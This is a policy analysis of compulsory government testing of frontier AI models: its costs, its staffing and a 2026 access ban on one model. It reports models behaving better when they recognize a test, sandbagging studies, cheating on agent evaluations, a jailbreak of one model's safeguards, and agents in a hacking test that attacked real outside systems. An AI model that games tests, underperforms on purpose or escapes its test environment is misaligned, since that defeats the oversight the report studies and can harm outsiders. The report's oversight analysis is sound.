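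Some newer models may change their behaviour simply because they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, tested only this one change to one task, and calls the work very tentative.

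Anthropic's figures also suggest that models' awareness of being tested is increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of the test appeared to have shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, which is what an official would most need to know.

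*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. That was an honest answer, and a compulsory scheme should allow testers to give it. The law would then have to specify whether a model without a usable result may be sold.

### Why unequal awareness spoils a comparison

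Suppose a model recognizes a test in a share *a* of runs. It misbehaves at rate *t* when it recognizes the test and at rate *r* otherwise, including in real use. The tester will measure

m = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Suppose two companies' models both misbehave in 20% of real sessions but in only 2% of sessions they recognize as tests. Model A recognizes the test 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. A's measured rate is then 5.6% and B's is 16.4%. Both models take the same test and misbehave equally often with customers, but A's measured rate is about a third of B's. Even if A misbehaved in 30% of real sessions, it would score 7.6%, and a pass mark of 10% would clear A and fail the better-behaved B.

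This can happen without the developer intending it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the test situation as they went through training aimed at capability. Officials can't apply a standard correction, because models differ in how aware they are of being tested, and some do worse under test. An outsider's best check is to run each scenario in more and less test-like versions and publish both results. If the results differ widely, neither reliably shows how the model will behave in real use. Comparing tests with records of real use, as OpenAI has started to do, is better still, but the government would depend on developers for those records.

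### Scoring below its ability

A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The usual sign is a score well below what the model's other results suggest. A badly worded prompt or a faulty tool can also cause such a low score.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined how well experts can detect deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the underperformers. Training on even a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the underperformers' full ability. But further training sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score afterward does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

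An official who wants to know how dangerous a model is can often ignore whether it was hiding the extra ability or had never fully developed it. Anyone with the weights could bring that ability out in either case, so the official should use the higher score. However, the tester needs permission to train the model, which a developer that keeps its weights private may refuse. The underperforming models in the study were also built to underperform, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models hold back.

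A model can also spoil a test by wrongly guessing what the test measures. Apollo Research, a private testing group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance. Forkast reports that the model tried to game the test, but in about 70% of the relevant samples it was completely wrong about what the testers were measuring. Its scores in those samples may reflect a strategy for a different test.

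### Scoring by cheating

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model the institute checked in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

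The institute had another AI model read the record of each run to find the cheating, and checked this monitor against examples that people had identified. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds. Asking the models about their own cheating was much less reliable, because they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. People also review the records for the capability results the institute publishes, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

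In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a tool that searches CAISI's old test records for cheating. Task designers can also close loopholes and state the rules clearly, which makes it easier to tell cheating from a misunderstanding.

Even when a tester catches a model cheating, the right score is not obvious. If a model completes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 10 of those 60, counting all 60 overstates the ability it has shown, while counting 50 assumes it could not have solved the other 10 honestly. The tester can close the loophole and rerun those 10 tasks, which takes time. Severe cheating may make the whole evaluation unusable. UK AISI says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing group.

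### What Gray Swan's results do to a pass mark

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary jobs. That test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

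Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in this test. Eight of the results appear below, and four of those come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
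| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The results are so far apart that almost any pass mark would fail the bottom two models. Each of the 25 scenarios counts for 4 points of the average, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16. Replacing a few scenarios would not make it pass.

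A pass mark could easily be arbitrary among the models with the best scores. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Anthropic models. With a pass mark of 3%, a company might therefore fail because of a single scenario. With a pass mark of 1%, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass and GPT-6.2 Sol would fail, although their scores differ by only 0.3 points.

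The choice of test also affects how models compare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but on a benchmark that peralice and colleagues are developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. A 20% threshold would separate the two models on that benchmark but not on Gray Swan's. Evaluation awareness could account for part of the difference.

A model could pass and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, a business that uses it for 100 similar jobs has about a 55% chance of it cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. A regulator would do better to publish the rates with their margins of error and use the pass mark only for extreme cases.

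Differences in how often models cheat also affect pass marks on capability tests. Two models might both score 60% on a set of hacking tasks. If one cheats in half its runs, testers would have to check its successes much more carefully before treating the scores as equal.

### Tests that nearly every strong model passes

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the scores of the best models, normally the top five, are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone could expect. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the Chinese models nearly matched the American ones on school mathematics but trailed badly on a private software test. An official who saw only the mathematics scores might have thought the models equally capable.

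A saturated test can still show that a model has a particular ability. If officials want to know whether a model can break into a simple website, a score of 99% is enough to show that it can. The score does not show how hard a target the model could break into, or which of two models is more dangerous.

Contamination makes benchmarks saturate sooner. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people copy them. The few hard, unleaked questions then provide most of the useful information, so a benchmark with 500 questions may effectively be a much smaller test.

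Saturation also undermines comparisons that rely on developers' own reports, because developers may stop reporting a test once top models score near its maximum. Several top models score above 90 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although Indian models had some of their strongest results on that test. The paper cautions that developers may also drop a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. A government that ran the same tests on every model itself would avoid these missing scores.

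Harder and more realistic tasks leave models more room for improvement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, met the standard the organization sets for its employees.

### Secret tasks and outside checks

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, as CAISI does with PortBench. This prevents outsiders from checking the items for mistakes, which even official testers make. UK AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert at the institute. A developer whose model failed a task like that would have good reason to want to see it.

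Keeping a test secret also gives only partial protection against contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five kinds according to the precaution each one defeats, and find that a private test set prevents only one. Another kind happens during the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model working on a public web-search benchmark recognized the test and obtained its protected answers. Angulo and colleagues propose that testers publish the contamination status of every score on a short form, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry. This would take little effort and would improve both public and secret tests.

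Outside checks would be especially important in a federal scheme, since the White House is not releasing its evaluation framework either (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Officials could keep current tasks secret but publish the scoring rules and a few examples. A small group of outside experts with security clearance could inspect the full set and, if a developer disputed a result, review the tasks its model had failed. Once officials retired a task, they could publish it with the models' answers, unless doing so would help someone build a weapon or break into a real system.

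## The staff, computers and money the work needs

Testing needs staff to rerun suspicious scores, close loopholes and read test records for signs of cheating. Only Congress can provide new money for this, so if a President made testing compulsory by executive order alone, agencies would have to do the work with their existing budgets. CAISI, the obvious place for much of it, had about 30 staff in May 2026, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. The count comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration.

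### The bodies that could do it

Several public bodies could test frontier models, though their published figures are patchy.

| Body | Staff | Money | Computing | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 30 (May 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Cloud servers; total not public | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| NSA | Classified | Classified | Classified | Not public |
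| Energy Department laboratories | No separate public figure for AI testing | No separate public figure | Three of the world's fastest supercomputers, shared with other research | Not public |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing | 22 in an early count of safeguard tests |
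| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists | About €9 million for outside testing help, tendered in 2025 | Not public | Not public |

The British institute, AISI, is by far the best equipped of those that publish figures. It reports a budget of £66 million a year (about $89 million) and technical staff from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole workforce at roughly 100 and says the institute also recruits from the intelligence agencies. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the pledge of an extra £120 million. If the institute spent this over three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60%.

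Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, a profile from the time of OpenAI's o1, reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 unnamed models, a count of models that is now out of date. About 62,000 of the attempts produced harmful behaviour, and no model withstood them all. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, describes two years of tests in hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute therefore has experience in each of the subjects that most worry American officials.

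The Energy Department's laboratories are the only civilian bodies with staff who design nuclear weapons and already hold the clearances to discuss them. The department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear weapons knowledge since 2024. Its supercomputers are less useful for testing than they sound, because scientists book them far in advance and testers need machines at short notice. The EU AI Office has to oversee a whole statute, and only some of its staff could run a test.

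The American agencies could divide the work into classified and unclassified tests. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to its official NIST page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The NSA would keep the classified hacking tests. The number of CAISI staff with security clearances is not public, so it is hard to tell how much of the NSA's work the center could share.

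### CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors between April and July, even though nearly everyone in Washington who discussed it in public wanted it to be bigger. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

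Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but the risk to a testing program is serious because a developer that disliked its result could ask that office to intervene.

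CAISI's position relative to the NSA also weakened. In early May, Federal News Network expected an order on testing to increase CAISI's workload, but the order gave the lead to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA. A week after the President signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let the NSA and CAISI work together. His office argues that the NSA brings expertise in cybersecurity, while CAISI has the trust of the leading laboratories and outside researchers. That trust matters less under a mandate than under a voluntary scheme, but testers would still need a developer's engineers to explain how an unfamiliar model works.

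The center's funding has not grown with the models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The President asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. But fiscal 2027 began in October under a stopgap law that holds agencies at their 2026 levels, and the loan had ended by then, so CAISI may have started the year with less money than it had in the spring.

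Congress has discussed much larger sums. A bill from Representative Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would give the center a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That amount is only a ceiling, and Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Obernolte called it "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in committee in June he proposed authorizing $100 million a year and removing the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. He then withdrew both amendments because nobody could yet say what the right numbers were. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

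Estimates from outside government vary even more:

- IFP thinks $26 million a year would pay for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI.
- The America First Policy Institute recommends $50–100 million.
- A proposal that the Federation of American Scientists published in 2025 would spend up to $155 million a year, after $155–275 million in set-up costs.

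These proposals describe different organizations. Much of IFP's $84 million would go to standards, meetings with industry and the study of foreign AI, none of which a testing mandate would need.

### How many testers a mandate would need

A better way to judge the budget is to work out the staff from the number of tests. Suppose that 40 models a year need a full evaluation, that each evaluation covers three risk areas, and that each area takes 12 person-weeks. A person-week is one person's work for a week. The total is

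40 × 3 × 12 = 1,440 person-weeks

A full-time tester works about 45 weeks a year after leave and training, so the scheme needs 1,440 / 45 = 32 testers. Each model takes 0.8 of a tester's year.

The three areas match the dangers on NIST's page, but the 12 person-weeks are a guess, since no testing body publishes its hours. The number of testers needed rises or falls in proportion to that figure, so if automation cut the work to four person-weeks, 11 testers would be enough. As a rough check, CAISI completed about 40 evaluations in the 21 months to May 2026, or 23 a year, which would take 18 testers under the same assumptions. A center with 30 staff could just about have supplied them. But CAISI may count a short test in one subject as an evaluation, in which case the agreement would be a coincidence.

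IFP's figures allow a rough price. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and the cost of running NIST. It assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing. For 32 testers, the yearly cost is between

32 × (1 + 1/10) × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $16 million

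and about $17 million with the larger support staff. The table applies the same method to other workloads. Two of them come from the earlier example of a cheap screen for 1,000 models, which passed on either 59 or 208 for full evaluation.

| Workload | Person-weeks | Testers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 models a year | 1,440 | 32 | $16–17 million |
| 59 models a year, after a lenient screen | 2,124 | 47 | $24–25 million |
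| 208 models a year, after a strict screen | 7,488 | 166 | $83–88 million |
| 400 models a year | 14,400 | 320 | $160–170 million |
| 8 models in one month | 288 | 67 | $34–36 million if they stay all year |

The last row matters most for a scheme with a deadline, because developers watch one another and often release models close together. Testing eight models takes 288 person-weeks, so finishing in 30 days (about 4.3 weeks) would require 67 people working at once. That is more than twice the 32 people who could test 40 models spread evenly over the year.

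Even 67 people may be too few, because a chemist cannot fill in for a hacker. Each risk area would need about 22 people. If the biology team had only ten, its share of the eight evaluations would take almost ten weeks.

An agency could keep 67 people and have them write new tests in the quiet months. That work is needed, and the estimate above covers only running tests. In IFP's larger budget, staff costs are $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and following the industry. Alternatively, the agency could borrow people from other departments or pay contractors during busy months. It could also ask for a longer deadline, but developers would object.

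Without money from Congress, an executive order could start a narrow testing mandate but probably could not sustain a broad one. NIST's main research account is about $1.1 billion a year, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. The smallest of these programs, at $17 million, would take about 2% of the flexible part. A program for 400 models would take more than a fifth, which would force NIST to close a good deal of other research. IFP also points to a Commerce Department fund for one-off investments, and to a law under which other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI.

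### The people who are hard to hire

Money alone would not solve the staffing problem. Someone testing a model's hacking ability must recognize when an unfinished attack is close to working. Someone testing its biology knowledge must know which steps of a procedure defeat most amateurs, since a model that explains only the easy steps adds little danger. Few people have this knowledge and can also run an AI agent, and AI companies want to hire them too. Britain's plans include £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, which will presumably compete for the same people.

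IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000. In 2025 leading American laboratories advertised research jobs at well over $300,000, not counting shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. NIST can pay some senior scientists above the normal scale, but nowhere near what those laboratories offer.

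Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service between other jobs. Some good people would accept, because the work is interesting and few other jobs offer a look at several companies' unreleased models. But if the average tester stayed two years, a team of 32 would have to replace 16 people every year. Testers who planned to return to industry might also hesitate to write a bad report on a likely employer's model. A rule against joining a company within a year of testing its model would reduce that conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

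Security clearances slow staffing further. A top secret clearance often takes six months or more, which is a quarter of a two-year tour, and the many AI researchers who are foreign citizens normally cannot get one. An agency could have uncleared staff run the unclassified tests and keep a small cleared team for the rest. The difficulty of getting staff cleared is another reason to classify as little of the testing as possible.

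### Computing for long tests

Testers also need computing power, and modern agent tests use a great deal of it. UK AISI has found that models' hacking scores keep rising as they get more tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that, as a result, "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

A rough calculation shows how expensive. If a model makes ten attempts at each of UK AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, it could use up to

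71 × 10 × 50 million = 35.5 billion tokens

At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, that comes to $71,000, though the real bill would be lower because many attempts would finish early. With the older limit of 2.5 million tokens, the maximum would be $3,550. In the estimate for 40 models, IFP's 8% for computing works out at about $27,000 per model for all three risk areas. A hacking test with a generous token limit could use all of that, leaving nothing for the other areas, such as biology. IFP's share for computing therefore looks too low for a scheme that tests hacking thoroughly, unless developers provide the computing for free. A mandate could require them to do so for closed models, but the government would have to pay for the computing to test open-weight models from abroad.

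Classified tests cost even more, because the government cannot run them on ordinary rented servers. They need guarded rooms and computers with no connection to public networks, and the largest models need many advanced chips at each site. The set-up costs of $155–275 million in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal are for facilities like these. An agency could save money by using secure computers that the NSA and the Energy Department already have, but its tests would then compete for computer time with those agencies' own work.

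### Models that got out of their tests

In 2026 several models reached real computers outside their tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. A week later, government testers had a similar incident. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given agents a hacking challenge with some of their safety filters off and open internet access, as an attacker would have. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour.

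The incident is awkward for supporters of government testing, since the institute was trying to protect people from this kind of attack. It is also good evidence that the institute's security team was paying attention and that the institute was willing to publish its own failure, which a testing body that worked in secret might not have done.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reviewed the tests' design. It resumed most of its testing at the end of September, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Under a mandate with a 30-day limit, a pause of almost two months would have forced officials either to let new models go untested or to delay their release. A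 compulsory scheme should therefore have a second secure test site and a rule for what happens to the deadline when testing has to stop.

In November 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends that anyone running such tests work out beforehand how an agent could misuse each tool or permission. It also advises them to give the agent as few permissions as possible, use passwords that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance warns against relying on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. That warning is especially sound for capability tests, because testers have often removed those safeguards on purpose.

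Containment requires someone to be on watch at all hours, which adds up to 8,760 hours a year. A tester who works 45 weeks of 40 hours provides 1,800 hours, so a single post needs about five people. That would add 15% to a team of 32. Software can do much of the watching, but somebody has to be awake to respond when it raises an alarm.

Cutting off internet access can also make a test less realistic. A model that can't look up a recent software flaw may score lower than it would in the hands of a real attacker. Testers can supply a saved copy of useful websites or allow connections only to sites they have approved. Both take work to set up, but much less than dealing with the aftermath if a government test attacked an outsider's computer.

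### Paying private evaluators to do it

The government could instead license private organizations to test models, as the FRONTIER Act would for the risk controls of the largest developers. METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, Gray Swan and other capable groups already exist. They can pay more than the civil service and hire faster, but they are small too and recruit from the same pool of specialists. If Congress created demand for 400 evaluations a year, licensed firms would also have to find about 320 testers, some of them probably from CAISI.

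The greater difficulty is the conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. An AI company could do the same, and an evaluator with only three or four possible clients would find it very hard to risk offending one.

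The government can weaken this link without paying for every test itself. It could collect a fee from each covered developer and assign the evaluators, so that no company picked its own. The fee would be small relative to the largest developers' spending. Forty evaluations would cost $17 million, and by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent that much about every four hours in the third quarter. But a compulsory fee would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

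The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research centres, which are private nonprofits that work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this manageable because the Defense Department already pays for the centres.

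This is the best of the private options for classified work. It removes the developer's influence but leaves the government's. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might be slow to tell their main customer that its threshold was wrong. The arrangement would work better if they also reported to CAISI or Congress.

Somebody also has to check the evaluators, whoever employs them. Inspectors check medical laboratories by sending each one an identical sample of known contents. Officials could similarly give every licensed evaluator a model that they had already tested thoroughly, without revealing the expected score. An evaluator that reported 30% when the others reported 60% would have to explain the difference.

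They could also repeat a random share of the evaluations. If private firms tested 400 models a year and the government retested one in ten, it would retest 40 models and again need 32 testers. Licensing therefore lets a government cover more models, but it would still need its own testing staff, about as large as all of CAISI.

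## Acting on the results and treating developers equally

After testing, officials must decide how to act on the results. They could send the developer a private note or take the model off the market, and evidence that easily justifies a note may be much too weak to justify a ban.

### From private advice to prohibition

| Response | Recent example or proposal | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
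| Private advice | Security guidance from the NSA under Senator Warner's bill | One credible finding |
| Publication | CAISI's reports on Chinese models | A finding that a second tester can reproduce, with its margin of error |
| Required fixes | A new filter for Fable 5 | A reproducible fault, and a test that will show whether the developer has fixed it |
| Limited release | Mythos 5 in late June 2026, for listed US organizations only | Signs that wide access would add a serious danger |
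| Delay | GPT-5.6, whose public launch waited until July 2026 | A serious warning sign that further testing can settle |
| Prohibition | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for 18 days in June 2026 | Repeated results, a comparison with rival models, and reasons why milder measures would fail |

The order is only approximate. Publishing a fault can hurt a company more than a confidential order to fix it, and nobody can take the information back. There are also steps in between. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the government slow a system down before shutting it off, according to Lieu's office.

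Harsher measures need better evidence because a mistake costs more. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose criminals using a model would do $1 billion of damage, and withdrawing it costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day. A 20-day withdrawal costs $400 million, so officials should be at least 40% sure of the danger before ordering one. A two-day pause costs $40 million, so they need to be only 4% sure, provided that testers can learn something useful in two days. If the damage would be $10 billion, being 4% sure is enough to justify the full 20 days. Officials who fear a disaster can therefore reasonably act on thin evidence, but they should start with a short pause and extend it only if the evidence of danger gets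 stronger.

### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

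Amazon researchers then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon took its concerns to the government, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could have access to either model. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

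Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the directive. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

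Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no specific details. Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As the company understood it, the jailbreak meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other models, including GPT-5.5, could also do. Anthropic argued that recalling products over faults this small would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It did not dispute that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

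That weekend Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. It had 126 signatures when SC Media covered it and nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that taking them away would hurt defenders most. Two security specialists publicly disagreed. Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat. Zack Korman thought the letter was contradictory and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

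The phrase "not uniquely good" is right about the jailbreak but doubtful about Mythos. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. In CAISI's tests, even the older Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning known browser flaws into attacks. The day before the directive, Senator Warner told a Senate committee that a Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. The Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that an unnamed official later confirmed a milder claim, that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so officials had good reason to take any report of a bypass seriously.

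The government removed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organizations use Mythos 5 without a licence because he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

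No court ruled on any of this. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Comparing models before restricting one

Six days into the shutdown, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had tested all models against the same standard. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the ability that worried him and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault first.

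Anthropic made the comparison itself, and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit code. The company stood to benefit from this result, but the experts' letter made a similar claim, and a government tester with Amazon's report could easily have checked it before 12 June.

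The comparison shows that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what else Fable 5 could have done with the same jailbreak, which may have been more dangerous. Testers should therefore have also run the jailbroken Fable 5 and its competitors on much harder targets. If, for example, Fable 5 had solved 34 of 40 hard tasks and the best rival on sale had solved 20, officials would have had a reason to restrict Fable 5 alone. They would have had no such reason if the scores had been 22 and 20.

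Treating developers equally also requires searching their models equally hard for faults. Testers had attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours, and Amazon's researchers had tried it too. If a competitor's model is never tested as hard, nobody will know of a jailbreak for it, and the company that let in the most testers will look the least safe. Before restricting one model over a jailbreak, officials should try about as hard to jailbreak its rivals.

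The government handled OpenAI differently. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, although the strongest version, Sol, had not crossed the company's critical threshold for hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one. CAISI tested the model further, and officials cleared it for wide release in early July.

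Officials gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI, partly because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. But they have published no measurements of either model that would show whether the difference in treatment matched a difference in danger.

In an emergency, officials may not have time for a full comparison first. They could restrict the model for a few days, run the comparison, and let the restriction lapse if the model turns out to be similar to its rivals. Repeating one jailbreak on a handful of rival models takes much less work than a complete evaluation.

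### The marginal-risk argument

Anthropic and the security experts were both arguing from marginal risk, the idea that officials should judge a model by how much danger it adds beyond that of the models people can already use. If a criminal who loses Fable 5 can switch to GPT-5.5 and do the same damage, withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody and does considerable harm to its honest users. In the earlier calculation, if 95% of the damage would happen anyway with other models, *H* falls from $1 billion to $50 million. A withdrawal costing $400 million would then be a mistake even if officials were certain that criminals were using the model.

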